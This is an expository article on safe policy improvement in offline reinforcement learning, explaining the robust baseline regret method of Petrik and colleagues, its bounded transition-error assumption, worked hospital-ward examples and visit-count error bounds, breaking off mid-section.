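# Safe policy improvement with an estimated model: the bounded transition-error assumption and the need to count states

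## What safe policy improvement asks for

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. The problem starts with a working rule for making decisions and records of what happened under it. The task is to compute a better rule from those records alone and to guarantee, before anyone uses it, that it will do at least as well as the old one.

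Hospitals are often in this position. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) used the records of 36,570 stays at Michigan Medicine by patients who needed oxygen in their first day. Each day, doctors had to decide whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, and their decisions varied a good deal. The team sorted patients into 60 conditions and computed a rule that leaves the decision to the doctors in 36 of them, recommends the doctors' majority choice in 22 and recommends the opposite in 2. Using test records from 2019, they estimated that the rule would cut deaths from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a 95% interval that just includes no reduction. They did not treat any patients by the rule. They had no reliable simulator and a live trial carried obvious risks, so they had to infer the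 5.7% from treatment that doctors had chosen without the rule.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes the same problem in online marketing, inventory control and finance, where the manager has data from the current strategy and will not deploy an untested one without some assurance about how the two compare. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) mentions an industrial example, gas turbines, where a conventional controller may already do the job and experiments on the running machine could be unsafe. In crop management, as *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out, the outcome of a decision may take years to appear, and a bad update could stay in effect all that time.

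### States, actions and returns

Researchers describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the decision maker can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each step, a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks rewards more the later they come, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action.

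An invented ward, much simpler than the real one, has all of these. A patient is in the ward, at home or dead. Each morning that the patient is in the ward, the doctor chooses either a standard treatment or a drastic one. After the standard treatment, the patient goes home with probability 0.4, stays in the ward with probability 0.5 and dies with probability 0.1. After the drastic treatment, these probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The reward is 100 for going home, −100 for dying and 0 for another day in the ward, much as in the scheme of Lee and colleagues. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward on the first day counts in full, a reward on the second is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward on the third by 0.81.

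"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. That is a strong assumption in medicine. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examine OVISS, a reinforcement learning study of when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. OVISS included more than 14,000 patients and described each by 14 current variables. Murray and colleagues object that this leaves out trends and earlier treatment, so patients who need different care can end up in the same state.

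A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

$$\rho(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ the transition probabilities and $r_t$ the reward at step $t$. For the ward this has a short form. Say that under some policy a patient goes home on a given day with probability $h$, stays with probability $s$ and dies with probability $d$. A patient who stays faces the same prospects again one day later, so $\rho = 100h - 100d + 0.9\,s\,\rho$, which gives

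$$\rho=\frac{100\,(h-d)}{1-0.9\,s}.$$

The baseline policy is the one already in use. Suppose the ward's doctors give the standard treatment on 99 mornings out of 100 and the drastic one on the other. Then $h=0.401$, $s=0.496$ and $d=0.103$, and the baseline's return is 53.8. Always giving the standard treatment would raise the return slightly, to 54.5, but always giving the drastic one would lower it to 11.0.

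Real baselines are harder to write down. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) remark in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* that nobody can expect to know the functional form of a doctor's behaviour. Lee and colleagues had to estimate their doctors' behaviour by averaging what the doctors did in each of the 60 conditions.

### How luck gets into an estimated model

The doctors in the invented ward know none of the transition probabilities. They have records, and the simplest estimate is the observed frequency:

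$$\hat P(x'\mid x,a)=\frac{N(x,a,x')}{N(x,a)}.$$

Here $N(x,a)$, the visit count, is the number of times the data show action $a$ in state $x$, and $N(x,a,x')$ is the number of those times that $x'$ came next. These fractions give an estimated model. The fraction is undefined when the visit count is zero, so that case needs a separate rule. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, disable the action in that state. This is the cautious choice, and some evidence supports it. Scholl and colleagues tested DUIPI, an older algorithm whose way of estimating the probabilities allowed it to pick actions absent from the data, and it performed much better once they blocked those actions wherever possible.

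A count of two is more misleading than a count of zero because, with two, the formula returns an ordinary-looking number. Suppose the ward's records cover 200 mornings. On 198 of them, the patient got the standard treatment and went home on 80, stayed on 98 and died on 20. On the other two, the patient got the drastic treatment and went home.

| Policy | Estimated chances (home, ward, dead) | True chances | Estimated return | True return |
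|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always standard | 0.404, 0.495, 0.101 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| Always drastic | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 100 | 11.0 |

The obvious next step is to treat the estimated model as correct and compute the best policy in it, which Petrik and colleagues call "solving the simulator". In the ward, that policy gives everybody the drastic treatment. Its return is 100 in the estimated model but 11.0 in the true one, well below the 53.8 of the baseline policy it replaces.

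With only two records of the drastic treatment, the bad policy is chosen about 35% of the time. Both patients go home with probability 0.25. With probability 0.1, one goes home and the other stays, and the estimated return is then 90.9, which still beats the standard treatment. More records of the standard treatment would not help, because the error is in the estimate for the drastic treatment.

Optimisation makes this worse as the number of options grows. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove that a single large overestimate can ruin the choice, whereas underestimates are tolerable as long as one good option escapes them. Their example has one state and 1,000 actions. One action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the data; the other 999 succeed 1% of the time and have one trial each. At least one of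 the 999 will almost certainly have succeeded on its only trial (the chance that none did is about 4 in 100,000), which gives it a perfect record. The good action will almost certainly have failed at least once in its 10,000 trials. Picking the action with the highest average therefore selects a bad one nearly every time.

Buckman and colleagues grant that the example may look contrived, but argue that choosing a policy in a process with many states is much like choosing among these actions, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and the data usually come from only a few policies.

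Laroche and colleagues observed the effect in a simulated grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Over many random datasets, policies optimised on the estimated model beat the baseline on average, but they were catastrophic fairly often. This sometimes happened even with very large datasets, because the baseline made some moves so rarely that the data contained them only once or twice.

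### The goal, stated formally

Write $P^*$ for the true transition probabilities, $\pi_b$ for the baseline and $\pi$ for the new policy. Safe policy improvement then requires

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi,P^*)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_b,P^*)-\zeta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses this form. Both returns are true returns, so a high score in the estimated model is not enough by itself. The slack $\zeta$ is the largest shortfall the user will accept, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a larger one. With $\zeta=2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the ward's new policy must have a true return of at least 51.8 with probability 95%. Optimising the estimated model falls well short of that probability, because it has a 35% chance of failure whenever the records hold two uses of the drastic treatment.

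The probability in the formula can be read in more than one way. One reading treats the data as random: another year's records would have led to a different estimate and a different new policy, and at most a share $\delta$ of such datasets may lead to a bad policy. Laroche and colleagues instead start from a reading that holds the dataset fixed and lets the probability range over the environments that could have produced it, each weighted by its posterior probability given the data. The quantities $\zeta$ and $\delta$ also appear in recent work on neural networks. For example, *Deep SPI* (2025) bounds an error term $\zeta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

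The inequality is easy to satisfy in useless ways. Returning the baseline unchanged satisfies it even with no slack, so the condition doesn't require an improvement, despite its name. If the slack $\zeta$ is large enough, every policy satisfies it. In the ward, where returns lie between −100 and 100, $\zeta=154$ is large enough. A guarantee is informative only when it is reported with the size of the slack and how often the method finds a better policy. For its experiments, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports separately how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline and how often it returns a strictly better one.

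Some methods build a model of the transition probabilities, as in the ward, and use it to evaluate new policies. Others work directly from the records without one. For instance, they may reweight the records (importance sampling) or, as in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, compute a lower confidence bound on the gain over the baseline.

### "Safe" means no worse than the baseline

Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true return is no lower than the baseline's. A policy that is safe in this sense can still cause harm. The definition is narrower than other uses of "safety" in reinforcement learning, which include exploring a hazardous environment without damage and letting people interrupt the agent.

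In the ward example, a change can be a safe improvement in the technical sense and still kill more patients. A third treatment could send 78% of patients home on the first day and kill the other 22%. Its return would be 56.0, above the baseline's 53.8, so switching every patient to it would qualify as a safe improvement, even though only 20.4% of patients eventually die under the baseline. This happens because the discount factor of 0.9 favors going home early enough to outweigh the extra deaths. At 0.99, the value Lee and colleagues chose, the baseline's return rises to 58.6 and the new treatment no longer qualifies.

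Rewards can distort the comparison in the same way. OVISS subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 whenever the dose of another drug, norepinephrine, went down. Murray and colleagues warn that such small rewards can add up over a stay and outweigh the penalty for dying. A guarantee about the return would have the same flaw.

If the current policy (the baseline) is bad, a new policy can be just as bad and still meet the requirement. Galesloot and colleagues make this point about the best-known family of methods, which falls back on the baseline wherever data are scarce. They note that its guarantee assumes the baseline is safe and sets no limit on actual harm. Their remedy is a shield, a filter that removes actions with too high a worst-case probability of leading to an unsafe state. To build it, someone must specify which states are unsafe, because neither the baseline nor the return supplies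 that information.

### Measuring the error of an estimate

In the table above the estimate for the standard treatment is close to the truth and the one for the drastic treatment is far from it. The usual measure of "far" is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

$$\big\|P^*(\cdot\mid x,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a)\big\|_1=\sum_{x'}\big|P^*(x'\mid x,a)-\hat P(x'\mid x,a)\big|.$$

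For the drastic treatment, the true chances are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 and the estimated ones are 1, 0 and 0, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1. For the standard treatment, it is 0.004 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.01. The largest possible distance is 2, which occurs when the two distributions have no outcome in common. Half the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For the drastic treatment that is 0.5, because the true chance of going home is 50% and the estimated chance is 100%.

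The hospital cannot calculate either distance because the sum contains the true probabilities, which it does not know. At best, it can have an error bound $e(x,a)$, an upper limit on the distance for each state and action. It can then require a new policy to be safe under every model within those limits.

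## The 2016 robust regret method and its bounded-error assumption

Petrik and colleagues built their 2016 method on this requirement. The user supplies an estimated model, an error bound for every state and action, the rewards (which the paper treats as known) and the baseline policy. The method returns the new policy. The user doesn't need to know the baseline's return.

### Assumption 1 and the uncertainty set

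The guarantee depends on one condition, which the paper labels Assumption 1. For every state $x$ and action $a$,

$$\big\|P^*(\cdot\mid x,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a)\big\|_1\le e(x,a).$$

Petrik and colleagues mention that the bounds can come from visit counts, through a formula that holds with high probability, or from knowledge of the particular problem. Their proofs work the same way in both cases, and would work even if the bounds were guesses, provided they were large enough.

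The estimates and the bounds together define the uncertainty set,

$$\Xi=\big\{\xi:\ \|\xi(\cdot\mid x,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid x,a)\|_1\le e(x,a)\ \text{ for all } x,a\big\}.$$

Each $\xi$ in the set is a complete model, with transition probabilities for every state and action. Assumption 1 means that the true model $P^*$ is one of them.

In the ward, suppose someone supplies an error bound of 0.02 for the standard treatment and 1.2 for the drastic one. Each probability can be off by at most half the bound. The chance of going home after the standard treatment, estimated at 0.404, is therefore between 0.394 and 0.414. After the drastic treatment, it is between 0.4 and 1, with the rest of the probability split in any way between staying and dying. The true probabilities (0.5, 0.1 and 0.4) lie within these limits, so Assumption 1 holds.

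A robust Markov decision process is a decision problem with a set of possible models instead of a single one. The usual approach is to maximise the return under the worst model in the set, as if an opponent picked the transition probabilities after seeing the policy. The set $\Xi$ is rectangular, which means that each state-action pair has its own error limit and the opponent can reach all the limits at once.

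Rectangular sets make the worst case easy to compute. For each state and action, the algorithm moves up to $e/2$ of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. It then updates the state values and repeats until they converge. But the result is pessimistic, because the calculation allows every estimate to be wrong in the harmful direction at once. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews this trade-off and gives a new proof that the problem is NP-hard without rectangularity, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The book-length introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a chapter on rectangular sets and also covers some special non-rectangular sets. One is called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" because it limits how many estimates can be badly wrong together.

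### Comparing both policies under the same model

Petrik and colleagues do not maximise the worst-case return. They maximise the worst-case gain over the baseline:

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big).$$

For each candidate policy, the inner part of the objective finds the model under which the candidate performs worst relative to the baseline. The outer part then selects the candidate that does best in this worst-case comparison. Regret usually means a shortfall against a reference policy, so the objective minimises the worst-case regret against the baseline, or robust baseline regret. Petrik and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Xu and Mannor, which measured regret against the optimal policy. A policy with small regret against the optimal policy could still perform worse than the baseline.

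The proof of safety takes two steps. Under every model, the baseline's gain over itself is zero, so the best candidate must have a worst-case gain of at least zero. The true model is in the set, so the true gain is at least as large as the worst-case gain. Therefore

$$\rho(\pi_S,P^*)-\rho(\pi_b,P^*)\ \ge\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big(\rho(\pi_S,\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

The guarantee has no slack, so $\zeta=0$ in the notation of the formal goal. If all the error bounds hold simultaneously with probability $1-\delta$, the new policy is safe with at least that probability.

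With the bounds of 0.02 and 1.2, the method leaves the ward's policy unchanged. The uncertainty set contains both the estimated model, in which always giving the drastic treatment returns 100, and a pessimistic model in which it returns −20. Giving the treatment more often than the doctors do would lose under the pessimistic model, and giving it less often would lose under the estimated one, so the only policy with no possible loss is to keep giving it one morning in 100. The method therefore misses the small real gain from always giving the standard treatment.

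An error bound that is too small has worse consequences. Suppose the hospital had set the bound for the drastic treatment at 0.4. In every model in the set, at least 80% of patients would then go home after one drastic treatment, and the treatment's worst-case return would be 60. The method would recommend it for everybody, with a guaranteed gain of at least 1.7, but the true result would be a loss of 42.8. The guarantee would fail because the proof requires the true model to be in the set, and here it is not.

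### Why separate worst and best cases reject good policies

The more familiar way to test a new policy uses two separate numbers, the worst return it could have and the best return the baseline could have. The new policy passes if

$$\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi,\xi)\ \ge\ \max_{\xi\in\Xi}\rho(\pi_b,\xi).$$

This test is also safe under Assumption 1, because the new policy's true return cannot be below the left side and the baseline's cannot be above the right side. But the two sides can come from different models, at most one of which is the true one, so a baseline can fail the test against itself. In the ward, with the bounds of 0.02 and 1.2, the baseline's return could be anything from 49.8 to 59.0, so it would fail with 49.8 on the left side and 59.0 on the right.

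Petrik and colleagues give an example in which the test rejects the optimal policy. The process starts in a state whose transitions are known exactly, where the baseline takes an action with reward 0 and the optimal policy takes one with reward 1. Both actions lead to a second state, where the two policies act identically and an uncertain outcome adds either 10 or −10 to the return.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
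|---|---|---|
| Return of the optimal policy | 11 | −9 |
| Return of the baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 |

The separate test compares −9 with +10 and keeps the baseline. The comparison under the same model shows a gain of 1 in both columns, so it switches. The forgone gain has no particular limit. If the optimal action in the starting state were worth 19 more than the baseline's, its worst-case return would be 9, and the separate test would still reject it.

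The same three researchers, Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, had set out the robust regret objective in a 2015 manuscript, *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, whose current copy is dated 2018. They compare it with three methods that assume the baseline's return is known and that accept or reject a new policy as a whole. To show the drawback of accepting or rejecting the whole policy, they describe a process with two unconnected halves, which is equally likely to start in either. The model is accurate in one half and poor in the other, so a sensible policy would optimise in the accurate half and keep the baseline in the other. A method that maximises the worst-case return can end up keeping the baseline in both, because the possible losses in the poorly modelled half pull down the total. The regret objective avoids this because a new policy that copies the baseline in an isolated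 part of the process earns the same there as the baseline under every model, so uncertainty about that part doesn't affect the difference between their returns.

In 2015 the researchers proved that the resulting policy is safe and derived a limit on how far it can fall short of the optimum, but they had only a heuristic for computing it. They noted that the problem could be NP-hard, and the 2016 paper proves that it is.

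### When only a random policy gains

Theorem 3 of Petrik and colleagues shows that an optimal policy for robust baseline regret may have to be randomized, whereas some deterministic policy is always optimal when the model is known exactly.

The paper's example begins with a choice between two actions. One gives a certain reward of 2. The other is a gamble that leads to a further choice between rewards of 2 and 3 under model A, but gives a reward of 1 and ends the process under model B. The baseline policy takes the gamble and, if it reaches the further choice, takes 2. Taking 3 there is clearly better, so every candidate policy worth considering does so.

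| Action at the start | Gain under model A | Gain under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, then take 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Take the certain 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Toss a fair coin between them | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither action alone guarantees a gain, because each has a model under which it only equals the baseline. The coin toss gains one half under both models because the two actions do badly under different ones. The same holds if the gamble can lead to either outcome with any probability. When the chance of reaching the further choice is $\lambda$, the two actions gain $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, which average one half. An estimate of $\lambda=0.5$ with an error bound of 1 would produce exactly this uncertainty set.

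The best deterministic policy guarantees 0 and the best random one guarantees 0.5, so no constant multiple of the first number can reach the second. A search limited to deterministic policies can therefore miss the entire guaranteed improvement. However, this improvement is an expected value. In a hospital, a random policy would mean randomising treatment between patients in the same condition, and the proof doesn't show whether doctors would accept that.

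### How transition errors become return errors

Assumption 1 limits errors in single steps, while safety concerns the return over all steps. Lemma 11 connects the two.

Fix a policy $\pi$ and take any model $\xi$ in the set. Let $v_\xi(x)$ be the return that $\pi$ would earn under $\xi$ from state $x$ onwards. Now follow $\pi$ in the true environment. At each step, the expected value of the next state depends on whether $P^*$ or $\xi$ governs that step. The discounted sum of these one-step differences is the whole difference in return:

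$$\rho(\pi,P^*)-\rho(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\sum_{x'}\big(P^*(x'\mid X_t,A_t)-\xi(x'\mid X_t,A_t)\big)\,v_\xi(x')\Big].$$

Here $X_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The inner sum cannot exceed the L1 distance between $P^*$ and $\xi$ times the largest value that any state can have. Both models are within $e$ of the estimate, so they are within $2e$ of each other. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, no state is worth more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This gives

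$$\big|\rho(\pi,P^*)-\rho(\pi,\xi)\big|\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \bar e(\pi),\qquad \bar e(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t e(X_t,A_t)\Big].$$

The quantity $\bar e(\pi)$ is the average error bound along the path that $\pi$ takes in the true environment, with early steps weighted more. If $\xi$ is the estimated model, the factor of 2 disappears because the estimate is within $e$ of the true model.

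The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters twice, once because a wrong step can lead to a state with a very different future and once because errors can occur at many steps. Its square is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99, so long-running problems need very accurate models for the formula to give a useful number.

We can calculate a tighter limit for the ward because every patient's future there is worth between −100 and 100. If every patient gets the drastic treatment, the expected discounted number of mornings in the ward is 1.1. With an error bound of 1.2, the estimated return can be off by at most about $100\times1.2\times1.1=132$, and it is actually off by 89. For the standard treatment, the limit is 3.6 and the actual error is 0.1.

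### Where the errors count: Theorems 5 and 8

The lemma also limits how far each method can fall short of the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$. Take first the policy $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ that is optimal in the estimated model. In that model it does at least as well as $\pi^*$. It can do worse in reality only because the estimated model undervalues $\pi^*$ or overvalues $\pi_{\text{sim}}$, and the lemma limits both errors:

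$$\rho(\pi^*,P^*)-\rho(\pi_{\text{sim}},P^*)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e(\pi^*)+\bar e(\pi_{\text{sim}})\big)\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \max_{x,a}e(x,a).$$

The right-hand side is the bound from Theorem 8. It uses the largest error over all states and actions because $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ can lead to those with the worst estimates, as the drastic treatment illustrates. The theorem does not guarantee that $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ is safe, since the baseline may be much closer to the optimum than this bound.

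For the robust regret policy, Theorem 5 gives

$$\rho(\pi^*,P^*)-\rho(\pi_S,P^*)\ \le\ \min\Big\{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e(\pi^*)+\bar e(\pi_b)\big),\ \ \rho(\pi^*,P^*)-\rho(\pi_b,P^*)\Big\}.$$

The last term restates the safety condition that the new policy is no further from the optimum than the baseline is. The other term includes only the errors for actions that the optimal policy and the baseline take in the states they reach, so a badly estimated action that neither takes has no effect on it. If the choice in the ward is between the two treatments, the error bound is 0.02 each morning under the optimal policy and averages about 0.03 under the baseline, while the largest bound is 1.2.

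Petrik and colleagues call Theorem 8 the weaker result for this reason, and they are right when some estimates are much worse than others. When all the error bounds are equal, however, the error term in Theorem 5 is twice the limit in Theorem 8, because Theorem 5 allows for a distance of $2e$ between models. In that case, the regret method's advantage is its safety.

The paper also shows that Theorem 5 cannot be improved in general. In its example, the baseline's action is truly worth 1 and the alternative $1+2\varepsilon$, but one model in the set gives both the value $1+\varepsilon$. The alternative then has a guaranteed gain of zero, so keeping the baseline is an equally good solution, and doing so forgoes the true gain of $2\varepsilon$. The same limit holds for the older method, which maximises the worst-case return and then applies the separate test, so Theorem 5 alone is no reason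 to prefer robust regret. The older method can still do far worse, as the example with −9 and +10 shows.

Both limits are often too large to be informative. No policy can fall short of the optimum by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and Theorem 8 improves on that only if the largest error bound is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. For a discount factor of 0.95, this threshold is 0.053. Laroche and colleagues report that in all their experiments the largest bound would have been 2, the maximum possible value. The robust regret policy, by contrast, remains safe even with very large bounds, usually because it is then the baseline.

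### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the model that minimises a fixed policy's return is a routine problem, because choosing the transition probabilities is itself a Markov decision process, and the choice can be made separately for each state.

When the opponent minimises the difference between two returns, it tries to lower the new policy's return and raise the baseline's, but it must use the same transition probabilities for both. The two policies may act differently later, so a next state that is bad for the new policy can be even worse for the baseline. The opponent's best choice in one state therefore depends on its choices in the others.

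Theorem 6 establishes that the problem is NP-hard. The proof translates the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science, into this setting. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. For example, "(a or b or not c) and (not a or d or b)" is true whenever b is true. In the translation, each choice of a transition stands for a truth value. One policy's return depends on whether every bracket contains something true, and the other's depends on whether each variable has the same value everywhere it occurs. The difference between the returns reaches its minimum of −2 only if some assignment makes the formula true.

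The theorem covers both finding the best policy and computing the guaranteed gain of a given policy, which seems easier. The set $\Xi$ is rectangular throughout, a property that makes ordinary robust problems tractable but does not help here.

The exception is when the transition probabilities of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. The baseline then has the same return under every model in the set. Subtracting this constant does not change which policy is best, so the problem reduces to maximising the worst-case return, which is solvable in polynomial time.

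### The approximate algorithm

Petrik and colleagues turn this exception into an algorithm. It replaces the error bounds with

$$\tilde e(x,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is the baseline's action in } x,\\ e(x,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and solves the resulting robust problem. In effect, it treats the baseline's behaviour as perfectly understood and every departure from it as risky.

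Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, the data often come from running the baseline, so its actions should have many records and accurate estimates. Second, an error in the transition probabilities often affects both policies alike, so it has little effect on the difference between them. This happens in the example with the uncertain 10 or −10, where the approximate algorithm finds the optimal policy.

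Neither reason is a proof. With some of the bounds set to zero, the set may no longer contain the true model, and the argument for safety fails. Suppose, for example, that the baseline's action wins a prize of 1 with probability 0.6, but this probability is estimated from the data as 0.5, and an alternative pays 0.55 for certain. The approximate algorithm switches to the alternative for an estimated gain of 0.05, but the switch actually loses 0.05. With an error bound of 0.2 on the baseline's action, the exact method would have included the true probability of 0.6 and kept the baseline.

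The argument about plentiful data also doesn't cover states that the baseline rarely visits, because running the baseline produces few records of its actions there. A new policy may lead to such a state and follow the baseline from there. The algorithm then treats the estimate for the baseline's action as exact, even if it comes from two or three records.

The 2016 paper also describes a method that needs less computation, the reward-adjusted Markov decision process. It subtracts $\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}e(x,a)$ from each reward and then optimises in the estimated model. A policy's penalised return is never higher than its true return, so a policy that passes the test with the penalised return is safe. The penalty is set as if any error could lose the largest possible future return, which makes the method more cautious than the one that maximises the worst-case return.

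| Method | What it maximises | Safe if Assumption 1 holds? | Solvable in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the estimated model | Return in the estimated model | No | Yes |
| Reward-adjusted | Return in the estimated model, less a penalty for error | Yes, with the separate test | Yes |
| Robust | Worst-case return | Yes, with the separate test | Yes |
| Robust baseline regret | Worst-case gain over the baseline | Yes | No known algorithm |
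| Approximate algorithm | Worst-case gain, with the baseline's errors set to zero | Only if those errors really are zero | Yes |

### The customer grid

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximate algorithm on a simulation of customers using a website. The states form a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows. The column is the stage of the customer's interaction with the site and determines the reward, which ranges from −3 to 5. The row represents a less visible property, such as the customer's satisfaction. The four actions are attempts to move the customer left, right, up or down.

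The row determines how often an attempt to move a customer left or right fails and sends the customer to a random column. The failure rate is 90% in one row, 20% in another and 30% in the third. The baseline is the policy that would be optimal if the rows did not exist. It plausibly represents a company that has a sensible strategy but overlooks one feature of its customers. It leaves room for improvement because moving a customer out of the row with the 90% failure rate makes later actions more effective.

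The researchers collected up to 3,000 transitions with a policy that chose actions at random, computed the error bounds from visit counts and averaged the improvement over 40 runs. With few samples, solving the estimated model could produce a policy with a return well below the baseline's. The approximate algorithm stayed above the baseline and did much better than all the other methods, because it changed the policy only where the model was accurate. Chow and colleagues had obtained a similar ranking on a problem of this kind, and the reward-adjusted method was the most cautious. The 2016 paper reports broadly similar results for buying and selling energy with a battery.

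The data in this experiment did not come from the baseline, so the baseline's actions had no more records than the others. The algorithm succeeded without the condition that was supposed to justify it, which suggests that the cancelling of shared errors may explain much of its success. However, an average over 40 runs is weak evidence of safety. A method that fails in one run out of 100 has a 67% chance of no failures in 40 runs, and even a few failures could be too small a share to notice in the average.

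### Three objections

Laroche and colleagues left the approximate algorithm out of their own comparisons and gave three reasons.

They consider it very restrictive to assume that the baseline's transitions contain no error. If the baseline sometimes takes every action in every state, as theirs did, the algorithm sets all the error bounds to zero and simply solves the estimated model. The ward has such a baseline, because its doctors give the drastic treatment one morning in 100. The algorithm would therefore treat the estimate from the two lucky records as exact and recommend the treatment for everybody. Petrik and colleagues define the baseline as deterministic, so the objection concerns a case outside their definition. But people who share a task, like the doctors in the study by Lee and colleagues, rarely all make the same decisions.

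Laroche and colleagues also object that the algorithm is too slow for anyone to measure its safety on more than simple tasks. They repeated their experiments on small problems 100,000 times and averaged the worst 1% of runs, a far more demanding check than 40 runs of the customer grid.

Their remaining objection is that the algorithm needs a conservative test to guarantee safety, and that this test always failed in their experiments. The published algorithm has neither the test nor a proof of safety. A user who wants a guarantee has to add the test, and these experiments suggest that the algorithm will then return the baseline policy.

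They did include the robust method that maximises the worst-case return. On their grid of 25 squares, its policies stayed in the middle, where data were plentiful, and did not head for the goal. A policy that never reaches the goal is certain to earn nothing, which is a better worst case than that of a route that might go wrong. The regret objective would rule such a policy out, because the baseline reaches the goal under some of the models in the set and the policy would do worse than the baseline there. With the separate test in place, the robust method returned the baseline for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories, each a complete run through the grid, because the error bounds calculated from visit counts were too large.

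## How many visits the error bound needs, from a 25-state grid to a screen image

Nothing in the ward's 200 records supports the error bounds of 0.02 and 1.2. A real hospital would have to derive its bounds, usually from the visit counts. In Appendix A of their paper, Petrik and colleagues give a formula that turns each count into a bound.

### From a count to an error bound

The data contain a given action in a given state $N$ times, and the action can lead to $m$ different next states. An event is any set of these next states, such as "home or still in the ward". If the L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is $\epsilon$, then the observed frequency of some event exceeds its true probability by $\epsilon/2$.

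For a single event, the observed frequency is an average of $N$ yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that this frequency exceeds the true probability by $\epsilon/2$ or more with probability at most $\exp(-N\epsilon^2/2)$. There are $2^m$ events, and two of them (the empty set and the set of all next states) can never be wrong. Adding up the probabilities for the others gives

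$$\Pr\big(\|P^*-\hat P\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\ \le\ (2^m-2)\exp\!\big(-N\epsilon^2/2\big).$$

Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published this inequality in 2003. The adding-up step, called a union bound, works because the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

Petrik and colleagues apply a union bound again to cover every state and action. With $|X|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are $|X||A|$ pairs, so each pair may fail with probability $\delta/(|X||A|)$. They do not assume that anyone knows which next states are possible, so $m$ has to be $|X|$. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives

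$$e(x,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(x,a)}\,\ln\frac{|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all these bounds hold at once, which is what Assumption 1 requires.

The appendix has no numerical examples, so we calculated the figures for the ward, the grid and the screen image from the formula. The ward has three states and two actions. With $\delta=0.05$, its 198 records of the standard treatment give an error bound of 0.26. Its two records of the drastic treatment give a bound of 2.6, which is uninformative because no L1 distance is larger than 2. The hospital would need about 34,000 records of the standard treatment to get a bound of 0.02, and 10 records of the drastic one to get a bound of 1.2.

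### What a grid of 25 states needs

The logarithm in the formula is a sum of two costs:

$$\ln\frac{|X||A|\,2^{|X|}}{\delta}=\ln\frac{|X||A|}{\delta}+|X|\ln 2.$$

The term $\ln(|X||A|/\delta)$ comes from requiring the bound to hold for all state-action pairs at once, and it grows very slowly. The term $|X|\ln 2$ comes from estimating a distribution over $|X|$ possible next states, and it doubles whenever the number of states doubles. With four actions and $\delta=0.05$, the numbers are as follows.

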